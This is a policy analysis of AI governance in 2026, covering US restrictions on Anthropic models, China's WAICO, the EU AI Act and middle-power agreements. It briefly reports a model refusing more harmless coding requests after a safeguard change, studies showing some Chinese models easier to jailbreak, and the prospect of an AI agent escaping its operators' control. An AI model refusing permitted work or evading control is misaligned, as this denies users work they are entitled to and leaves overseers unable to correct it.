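Trump has called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke", which led some to suspect a political motive for the US restrictions on its models. The government had evidently become nervous about other companies' models too, because it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

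Members of Congress questioned the method. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, described the order as a significant new use of export control powers. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026), so one department could cut off every foreign user of a commercial product in a single afternoon.

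### Trusted partners at Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, gathered in Evian, France, on 15 June, three days after the order. "The other six are quite annoyed and upset," Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). He thought the United States was starting to use AI as a weapon against its allies.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to the most advanced American models. The partners could use them to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Macron discussed the idea with the other G7 leaders and with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who joined a working session on the last day.

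The leaders did not adopt it. The G7 leaders' economic statement has one paragraph on AI and does not mention trusted partners. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central banks to study the effects of frontier models on finance, productivity and jobs. They also ask the G7's cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice, and encourage cyber security agencies to talk to each other. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) notes that the leaders did not address the other members' concerns about how American and Chinese AI is used on their territory. The G7 Research Group judges the summit more favourably, saying that it made up in substance for its small share of digital commitments. That seems generous, given that the members most affected by the June order received no assurance about the next one.

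Work on common methods has continued at a lower level. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about creating an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States taking part. According to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), the French chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about incidents and the risks of frontier models, and recommended using the work of existing standards bodies. It mentioned a dedicated high-level group only as an option. Although the United States objects to global governance, it evidently accepts technical work among seven friendly governments.

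### Does market share set the rules?

Defenders of the strategy argue that market share sets rules faster than treaties do, and the Fable 5 affair partly supports them. American officials raised a concern, the company changed its safeguards, and less than three weeks later the new version applied to users worldwide. It also refused more harmless coding requests than before, which those users had to accept. The UN's Global Mechanism took far longer to negotiate and cannot change a product.

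Foreign demand has also held up. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while the order still barred its citizens from Fable 5. At Evian, the other governments complained that they had too little access to American models, and Macron asked for more. Foreign customers also keep buying without help from the exports program. Anthropic reports that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries, and that the government of Alberta in Canada uses it to find flaws in its own systems.

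Critics reply that sudden restrictions push buyers to look elsewhere. Rieger (2026) wrote in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, a report for Canadian readers, that the order "sent shockwaves through tech". Several allied governments have since looked harder for suppliers they can control. Anthropic's own tests strengthen the critics' case. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, the order denied allies an American product but left them free to download a Chinese one that could do that job. An unreliable American supply gives companies another reason to choose Chinese models.

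So far there is little evidence that buyers are leaving. Most of it is complaints and plans, and the governments that complained loudest have kept asking for American models. But six months is too short to judge, because a government cannot replace its data centres or train a frontier model in that time. A decision in June 2026 to reduce dependence would hardly show up in sales by December. The November rule may be a better test, because it affects data centre operators with contracts to honour and a deadline in February. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica and now needs American licences for chips it could previously import without them.

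The strategy has limited reach even where it works. American terms bind American companies' customers, and China's leading developers are building an industry that needs those companies less. A licence condition can keep a Chinese company out of a Malaysian data centre, but it cannot get Beijing to report an accident or test a model before release. Selling more chips does not make American laboratories safer either. The United States would still have to negotiate on those matters.

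Allies would find the restrictions easier to accept if they could predict them. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical evidence. No such process existed by December 2026. The export category for model weights is gone, so the next restriction would probably come as another letter to a single company, and foreign customers would learn of it when the model stopped working.

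## What is China building, and how would it work?

China offers other governments technology and membership of an international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has its headquarters in Shanghai and is open to any state. By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members, most of them developing countries, but had not started work. Chinese officials describe it as a way to bring AI skills and tools to countries that lack them. Critics expect it to spread Chinese rules and suppliers too. It could easily do both, since China is the only member with models near the frontier and has promised most of the help on offer.

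### From principles to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding statement of principles, in October 2023. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces two of WAICO's ideas to the initiative. The first is that governments should respect national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the second is that AI should develop as a global public good within a UN framework.

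China then made practical offers. In 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on capacity building and published its own plan for training and technical help. It also formed a Group of Friends to support this work. China and Zambia chair the group, which includes about 80 countries and UN bodies, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis.

Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, alongside a Global AI Governance Action Plan whose 13 points include safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. The White House had published its own AI Action Plan three days earlier. That November, Xi put the proposal to other leaders at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. He said members could cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and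 technological standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

On 17 June 2026 the Chinese government released *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper on international institutions in general, and officials used the launch to promote WAICO. Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of China's economic planning agency, said that China rejected closed development models and technological monopolies (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). His remark had extra force because it came five days after the American order against Anthropic, though he may not have had the order in mind.

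Twenty-nine governments signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li proposed it, which is quick for a treaty. The UN's Global Mechanism took much longer, but its text had to satisfy every state, while China needed agreement only from the states willing to sign.

### What the agreement creates

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation. Caixin Global notes that it is outside the UN system, although its members commit to following the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance on AI and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

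A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. It can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, so the United States or a UN agency could in principle attend without joining. The organisation's functions include harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states.

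Chinese officials have set three priorities for WAICO, according to the Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026). The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them. The third is to support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact, a UN plan for digital cooperation.

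The matching service best shows what WAICO might do from day to day. Suppose Senegal's weather agency wants an AI system to predict floods. The Secretariat could introduce the agency to a member that has one, probably China. Chinese engineers might install the system on Senegalese servers and train local staff to run it. China says joining WAICO does not restrict a country's cooperation with others, so Senegal could also buy a package through the American AI Exports Program. Kazakhstan already belongs to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica.

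The agreement contains rules for making decisions, but it is unclear from the official announcements whether the Council needs a majority or a consensus, or whether China has any special vote. A consensus rule would let Brazil or Lesotho block a Chinese proposal. It is also unclear who will pay for WAICO. If China funds most of the budget, it will probably have a large say in what the Secretariat does, whatever the voting rules are. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová also points out how little outsiders know about WAICO's funding and operation.

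Members' duties are equally uncertain. Sun and Zhou say membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That suggests light obligations, but it would still allow constraints that the Council considers necessary.

The announcements also leave out how many states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify the agreement and would push to get the organisation running (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). No other country appears to have ratified it by early December, and the Council does not appear to have met.

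### Who signed and who stayed out

The foreign ministry's account of the ceremony names only some of the signatories. SESEC gives a fuller list, drawn partly from ministry material. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. That brings the total to 37. In November Guo gave the total as 38 without naming the latest member.

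| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
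| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Five of the 19 countries in the G20 group of large economies are on the list: Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. No G7 country is, and neither are India, South Korea, Australia, Mexico or Saudi Arabia. India is the only founding member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, to stay out, and it sent a fairly junior delegation to Shanghai, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. Two newer BRICS members, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, are also missing.

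Many governments attended the conference without joining. Official representatives came from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's prime minister spoke there, but Thailand is not among the 37 that joined.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, although Russia, Belarus and Serbia do not fit that description. The members' political systems also differ, ranging from democracies such as Brazil and South Africa to some of China's closest authoritarian partners. Most members do share limited technical capacity. They are potential users of advanced AI, and an agreement among them on how to build it would bind only one country close to the frontier, China.

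### Training, models and infrastructure

When he opened the conference on 17 July, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also announced AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). China will supply Mazu, its AI system for early weather warnings, to 30 countries, according to Caixin Global.

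The training offer of 1,000 places a year is useful but small. If the other 37 founding members shared the places equally and nobody else took part, each would get 27 a year. That could give a ministry a competent AI team but would not staff a national industry.

Some of this work began before WAICO. China opened a BRICS centre for AI cooperation in Shanghai in January 2025, and it has another centre with Laos. Blablová thinks WAICO is mostly a new framework for help that China already gives country by country. A shared framework could still be useful, as the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise has been for cyber security, but WAICO would have less to coordinate as long as nearly all the help comes from one donor.

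Open-weight models are probably a stronger attraction than training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 just before the conference, and in August it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of models, behind two versions of Claude. By then, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, according to figures that Chatham House cites. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in the last week of June, 78% more than American ones.

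The OpenRouter figure is the best sign so far of a shift towards Chinese suppliers, but it needs careful interpretation. Anthropic's newest models were unavailable that week because of the American order. Developers on such a marketplace also probably care more about price than banks or governments with long contracts do. Downloading a Chinese model doesn't require joining WAICO, so heavy use of Qwen in a country is weak evidence of its government's view of Chinese proposals.

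Running the largest models also takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it fills about 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. At the conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for developing countries to get better access to computing power as well as models. The reported pledges from Xi's speech include no amount of computing power. Chinese companies do sell infrastructure abroad, and Basu notes that Huawei is already critical to the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. But these are mostly commercial sales that started long before WAICO.

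China may also restrict access to its models. Government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights, according to a Financial Times report that Chatham House cites. Existing copies would keep working after a ban, but their users would not get the next version. The companies also have a commercial reason to be more cautious about releasing weights. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that developers cannot charge much for a model that anyone may copy. Chinese laboratories compete so hard on price that some may lack the money to keep up.

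Before WAICO, China launched a parallel body for data, the World Data Organization, which is based in Beijing. SESEC describes the two bodies as a pair, with Beijing as the centre for data governance and Shanghai for AI. The subjects overlap in practice. For example, a country that wants a good AI model in its own language needs rules for collecting and sharing the text to train it.

### Digital sovereignty

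Chinese officials use the idea of digital sovereignty to argue that every country should be able to develop AI for itself and that each government should decide how to govern AI on its own territory.

Guo made the first claim on 26 October, saying that every country has a right to "foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). According to Li and Xie's *外交部：欢迎更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), China had just published a progress report on its capacity-building plan, which treats access to technology as a starting point and independent development as the goal. This message is attractive to governments that watched Fable 5 stop working in June, because nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off an open-weight model that runs on a country's own servers.

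Independence is harder to achieve than access. China, unlike the United States, describes its exports as a route to independence, but a ministry can come to depend on Chinese tools and updates just as it can on American ones. India's World warns that such dependence can outlast formal agreements because it becomes part of everyday systems.

Critics object more strongly to the claim about governments. Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control rather than protect individual liberties, and that it wants other countries to adopt this view. For example, he says a Chinese language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever it runs. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group, argues in the CEIAS collection that China's version of sovereignty frees governments from international human rights law. He expects WAICO to make Chinese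 practice look normal through training, research and technical standards, without needing to replace any existing body.

Skilled users can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of its censorship. A ministry with few engineers will more likely use it unmodified, so Basu's concern is reasonable. But his own account of how internet controls spread suggests that China's example matters less than domestic politics. Few countries at first copied China's censorship of foreign websites. Internet shutdowns and blocking later spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia, as well as to Iran and Russia, but Basu attributes this mostly to those countries' own politics rather than imitation of China.

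China responds that each country chooses its own path and partners, and WAICO's apparently light terms are consistent with that. This answers the charge of coercion, but not Caster's argument that officials may adopt Chinese methods simply because those are the ones they have learned.

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but that was out of date within two months. His broader view, that they are unlikely to adopt the Chinese approach wholesale, still seems right. Joining a body that requires so little of its members is weak evidence that a government shares Beijing's ideas about state control.

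### The UN, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

China's 2025 Action Plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, yet China has built its own organisation outside the UN. Caster argues that this fits a pattern in which Chinese officials use the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions that Beijing leads. Within the UN, they prefer processes where only governments decide, rather than those that include companies and civil society, such as the Internet Governance Forum.

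Basu expects China to build agreement among friendly governments in WAICO and then coordinate their positions at the UN. WAICO's 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly. Even if they all voted together, which is far from certain, they would need about 60 more countries for a majority.

China has used BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security and economic group, in a similar way. In July 2025, BRICS leaders, including India's prime minister, issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro that supported a central role for the UN in AI governance. Two months later, SCO leaders also supported a core role for the UN and welcomed China's capacity-building plan and its Group of Friends, according to GMT8 Press (2025).

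The SCO statement also showed who might join WAICO. Its preamble, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, names nine of the ten member states, leaving out India. All nine have since signed the WAICO agreement. India's World expects Beijing to recruit more members through both groups. India could complicate that because both normally work by consensus, but the SCO text suggests the others are willing to go ahead without it.

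The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed WAICO. He attended the signing and the next day called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He praised Chinese open-source models for making AI more accessible. He also said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, and warned that it could destabilise global security and widen the gap between rich and poor.

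These quotations come from Chinese media, which may have picked the warmest passages. Still, Guterres's presence makes it hard to describe WAICO as simply hostile to the UN. His presence doesn't give the UN any control over WAICO, and the agreement appears to offer a UN body at most a seat as an observer. The UN and WAICO may also end up doing similar work, since Guterres said the UN would soon propose its own fund for AI development.

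### Development ahead of safety

Safety has a small place in WAICO's plans. The founding agreement lists reducing risks and promoting trustworthy AI among the organisation's aims, but none of the three priorities deals with testing dangerous models or warning other countries about accidents. Blablová observes that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of giving AI capabilities to states that lack them. Former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar told a panel at the conference that governance should not begin with regulation, because countries first need a chance to benefit from the technology.

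Chinese officials say that leaving countries out is itself a danger. Xi spoke in Shanghai of preventing a "new historical injustice in AI". *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that governance lags behind the technology and that developing countries have far too little say in it. The case for including them is partly about safety, since a health ministry without AI specialists cannot judge whether a diagnostic system is safe for its hospitals.

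In the same speech, Xi also called for security measures, including laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems, and said that AI must stay under human control. Chatham House says that in China, human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. China also regulates AI closely at home, so WAICO's light approach reflects what Beijing wants to ask of other governments more than a general dislike of rules.

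WAICO could do useful safety work if its members wanted it to. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. Many WAICO members are likely to depend on those models, so they have good reason to ask Chinese developers for better testing, and the Council can create a working group on it. But China would have to let other members examine its companies' products and publish their findings, which it has not yet offered to do.

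## Where do Europe, other middle powers and the Global South stand?

The European Union's AI law covers all companies that sell in its market, wherever they are based. Other middle powers, states with substantial economic or technical strength that do not lead at the AI frontier, have smaller markets. In 2026 several signed agreements with the EU or with each other, mainly to depend less on foreign technology. Many governments in the Global South, the diplomatic grouping of developing countries, deal with American, Chinese and European partners at the same time.

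### Rules attached to a market

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It permits high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, if the supplier manages the risks, keeps records and makes human oversight possible. The Act has a lighter requirement for chatbots and image generators, that people be told they are dealing with AI, and no requirements for most other uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. For the most powerful models, they must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents, and an EU code of practice sets out one way to do so.

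The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. For example, a company in Seoul that sells a recruitment tool to a French retailer must meet the same requirements under the high-risk rules as a French competitor, even if it has no office in Europe. If it sells the tool only to Korean employers hiring in Korea, the Act does not affect it.

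Those high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendments also added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of the transparency rules since August 2026.

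On 2 August 2026, the most important date for frontier AI, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and order the developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

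American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe answer to the same regulator, the European Commission. Neither Washington nor Beijing has that kind of authority over the other's companies. But the Commission's power depends on a company wanting European customers, and the EU AI Act exempts military systems. The Act also does little about a Chinese open-weight model that somebody downloads and misuses outside the EU.

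### Do other countries copy the AI Act?

Supporters of the Act hoped it would repeat the success of the EU's data protection law, which many companies applied worldwide and many legislatures imitated. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern the "Brussels effect". The effect appears weaker for AI, judging by the laws passed or proposed so far.

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, a few months after the European Act entered into force. The Korean law has a category of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in health care, hiring and lending. It also requires labels on AI-generated content and makes large foreign providers appoint a representative in Korea. These provisions resemble the European Act's, but the Korean law bans no uses of AI, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is too small to deter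 any frontier developer. The law took effect in January 2026, so Korean companies had to follow rules on high-impact systems almost two years before the equivalent European rules were due.

Brazil's bill is closer to the European model. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 bans some uses as an "excessive" risk, places duties on high-risk ones and sets fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil. Unlike the European Act, it also requires developers to pay for copyrighted work they use in training. The Chamber of Deputies must also approve the bill before it can become law. Japan's 2025 law, by contrast, promotes AI and contains no penalties for companies.

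Legislators elsewhere have thus adopted Europe's categories more readily than its penalties. Common categories still help, because a company that has documented a system for the EU has done some of the work needed to comply in South Korea. But the EU's delay in applying its high-risk rules makes it a less useful example. Brazilian legislators, for instance, will have no European results before 2028 to show whether the rules work or what they cost.

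### The Council of Europe's convention

The EU has also signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that other governments can join without adopting the AI Act. It requires governments to assess and manage the risks that their AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout each system's life. They must also give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The treaty does not cover national defence.

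Each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention chooses how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will do so through the AI Act. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. This flexibility makes the treaty easier to sign, but two parties may treat the same developer quite differently.

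The convention is better suited to dealing with a biased welfare algorithm than with an AI agent that escapes its operators' control. Governments could apply the convention's general duty to manage risks to both, but the text sets no capability thresholds or required tests for frontier models and has no procedure for warning other countries of an accident.

Albania became the 21st signatory to the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The others include Canada, Georgia, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. The EU signed on behalf of its members, so the convention involves many more than 21 countries. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least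 four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

The United States signed on the opening day in September 2024, under Joe Biden. The Dutch database still lists its signature, which suggests that the Trump administration has not formally withdrawn it. But the signature now has little practical effect, because ratification would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate and the president, and Trump rejects global rules for AI.

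### Agreements between middle powers

Canada and Germany moved first, when their ministers signed a declaration on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance on 14 February 2026. The declaration covers secure computing infrastructure, research, commercial use and training, and the alliance is meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026). Two months later, the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that it would buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, which *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) presents as a result of the alliance. Canada issued a similar statement with Finland in April.

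At a summit on 10 June, the EU and South Korea signed a digital trade agreement with binding rules and agreed to conclude a separate "Cooperation Arrangement on AI". Their *Joint Statement following the 11th European Union* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), recognises the importance of AI safety and mentions security concerns about malicious use.

Two days later the EU and Brazil signed a Digital Partnership covering data governance, AI, digital infrastructure, online platforms and digital public services (European Commission, *EU and Brazil deepen ties through Digital Partnership*, 2026). The most specific result was an administrative agreement on protecting children online. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, presented the partnership as part of an effort to rely less on American technology (Malheiros, *EU deepens Brazil ties, seeks less reliance on US tech*,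 2026).

On 12 June, the day the EU and Brazil signed, Washington issued the order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, so the negotiators of these agreements must have started from older worries. On 3 June the Commission had proposed measures to support European chips, cloud services and open-source software, and Canada published a national AI strategy the next day. The order probably made these worries more urgent.

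None of the agreements does much about AI risk. The Korean statement addresses it most clearly but sets up no joint tests or system for reporting incidents. The declaration by Canada and Germany names one possible safety project, cooperation with LawZero, but lists it only as an area for future work. LawZero is a Canadian nonprofit, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that works on AI systems designed to be safe from the start. All of these governments were trying to secure technology they could control, and they can get a reliable supply of computing power without agreeing on which uses of it would be dangerous.

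### Why governments join more than one camp

The groupings offer different things and require little in return. A government can look to Pax Silica for chips and investment, and to WAICO for training. It may be worse off leaving either one out than joining both. Simanjuntak (2026), of the Asia Society Policy Institute, calls this hedging and thinks most Southeast Asian governments do it because they see Pax Silica as a bet on visible alignment with Washington.

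Joining a group is weak evidence of which side a country prefers, as Singapore shows. In a 2026 survey by ISEAS, a Singaporean research institute, 66.3% of respondents from Singapore said they would choose China over the United States if forced to, up from 47.1% the year before. Yet Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. It trades heavily with China and lets American forces use its air and naval bases. Simanjuntak interprets its signature as an easy way to avoid leaning too far towards Beijing. The Philippines had a more material reason to sign, since it gets a 4,000-acre industrial zone that an ordinary trade deal might not have provided.

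**Brazil** signed its partnership with the EU five weeks before it helped to found WAICO. In 2019 it was among the first countries to endorse the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Virkkunen described Brazil as committed to open markets and a rules-based order. The Chinese-backed Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) instead links Brazil's membership of WAICO to its talks with China on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, and to concern about unequal access to AI. Since November, Brazil's access to advanced American chips has depended on export licences from Washington.

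**Indonesia** signed a trade agreement with the United States in February 2026 that includes provisions on critical minerals. It joined WAICO in July but has stayed out of Pax Silica. According to Simanjuntak, this is because a bilateral deal brings much of the same investment and market access without formal alignment. Malaysia and Cambodia made the same choice, signing American trade deals in October 2025 and WAICO's agreement nine months later. Indonesia has a good bargaining position because it and the Philippines produce most of Southeast Asia's critical minerals. Its position on chips is weaker because the November licence requirement also applies to it.

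**Tanzania** joined WAICO at the end of July. Chinese companies built its national fibre network with Chinese state loans. But Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's ICT Commission, said in an interview for *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) that "America leads the pack" and that China was "just catching up". He is developing a national AI model that local start-ups could build on using either American or Chinese technology. Cameroon, another WAICO member, is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

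African governments' public reasons for joining WAICO are often too general to explain much. Ethiopia's technology ministry said membership reflected its "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). What governments buy and build is better evidence of where they stand. Capelouto found many officials wary of Chinese models whose training data is secret, but Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco seem less worried about using them.

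### How firm are the blocs?

The table shows ten states chosen for their variety. Under OECD, "Principles" means a state has endorsed the organisation's non-binding AI Principles, which cover human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, among other things. "Partnership" means the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists a state as a member of the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts, but the state was not among those that endorsed the Principles in 2019. A dash means the state is not on the lists used here.

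| State | WAICO | Pax Silica | Council of Europe convention | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | – | – | Principles |
| Georgia | Yes | – | Signed | – |
| Germany | – | Yes | Through the EU | Principles |
| India | – | Yes | – | Partnership |
| Indonesia | Yes | – | – | – |
| Japan | – | Yes | Signed | Principles |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| South Korea | – | Yes | – | Principles |
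| Tanzania | Yes | – | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | – | Yes | – | – |

Few countries are in both WAICO and Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 of the 24 parties that had signed Pax Silica by June. Of those 21, only Kazakhstan is also among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists. By contrast, 11 of the 21 have signed the Council of Europe's convention, either directly or through the EU. The convention and WAICO share one signatory, Georgia.

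The American and European groupings therefore share many members, while the American and Chinese ones share very few. This makes countries look more firmly divided between the United States and China than talk of hedging suggests. Governments seem to hedge mainly through trade deals, purchases and bilateral partnerships, and are more cautious about formally joining a grouping. China says WAICO does not restrict its members' other ties, so some of this caution may come from fear of how Washington would react.

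The existing overlap in membership may be shrinking at the centre of Pax Silica. On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed a further Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups, including ones on technology security and the adoption of advanced AI. Neither Kazakhstan nor the EU was among them, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). If the working groups decide who gets chips and investment, ordinary membership will be worth less. The groups are still only proposals, and it is unclear how much money the United States has committed to the initiative.

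### Could middle powers broker or force an agreement?

Scott describes governments from Canada to South Korea as building a possible counterweight to the United States and China. Some advocates hope such a group could get the two countries to reach an agreement on AI risk, by mediating between them or by imposing consequences if they refuse.

Washington and Beijing have little use for a mediator, because they already talk directly and set up their dialogue without one. A third country could still supply facts that both accept. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading Chinese open-weight models, and its findings might help when the two governments distrust each other's. But Britain belongs to Pax Silica, so Beijing might prefer a tester from a non-member, such as Brazil, if one built an equally good laboratory.

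The case that middle powers could force the United States and China to coordinate on AI risk depends on what the two countries need from them. The EU has a large market and, since August, the power to inspect models and fine their developers. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI processors use. If these governments acted together, they could slow frontier AI development in both countries.

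The middle powers would have great difficulty acting together. Only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is outside the United States and China. If they tried to use the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML as leverage, the United States could retaliate by withholding the American parts those machines contain. South Korea, Japan and much of Europe also depend on American military protection. The Dutch government has used its control over ASML's exports to keep advanced machines from China, as the United States wanted.

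Southeast Asian governments could bargain together for useful terms, such as advance notice before Washington restricts access to a frontier model. But Simanjuntak points out that the Philippines and Indonesia have most of the region's minerals, and therefore the most to gain from separate deals. The Netherlands and South Korea have the same incentive because of their chip industries. After the June cut-off, India asked Washington for its own reassurance, and the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration within two weeks.

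Europe's call in September for binding safety measures persuaded neither Washington nor Beijing, and the sceptics have the better argument that middle powers cannot force the two governments to sign an agreement. Middle powers have more influence over companies. If the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan all required the same safety test before a frontier model went on sale, American and Chinese developers would have to pass it or give up those customers, even if their governments objected. The EU already has much of the legal power it would need to require such a test. But none of the agreements that middle powers signed in 2026 commits them to writing one.

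## Which forums still include both the United States and China?

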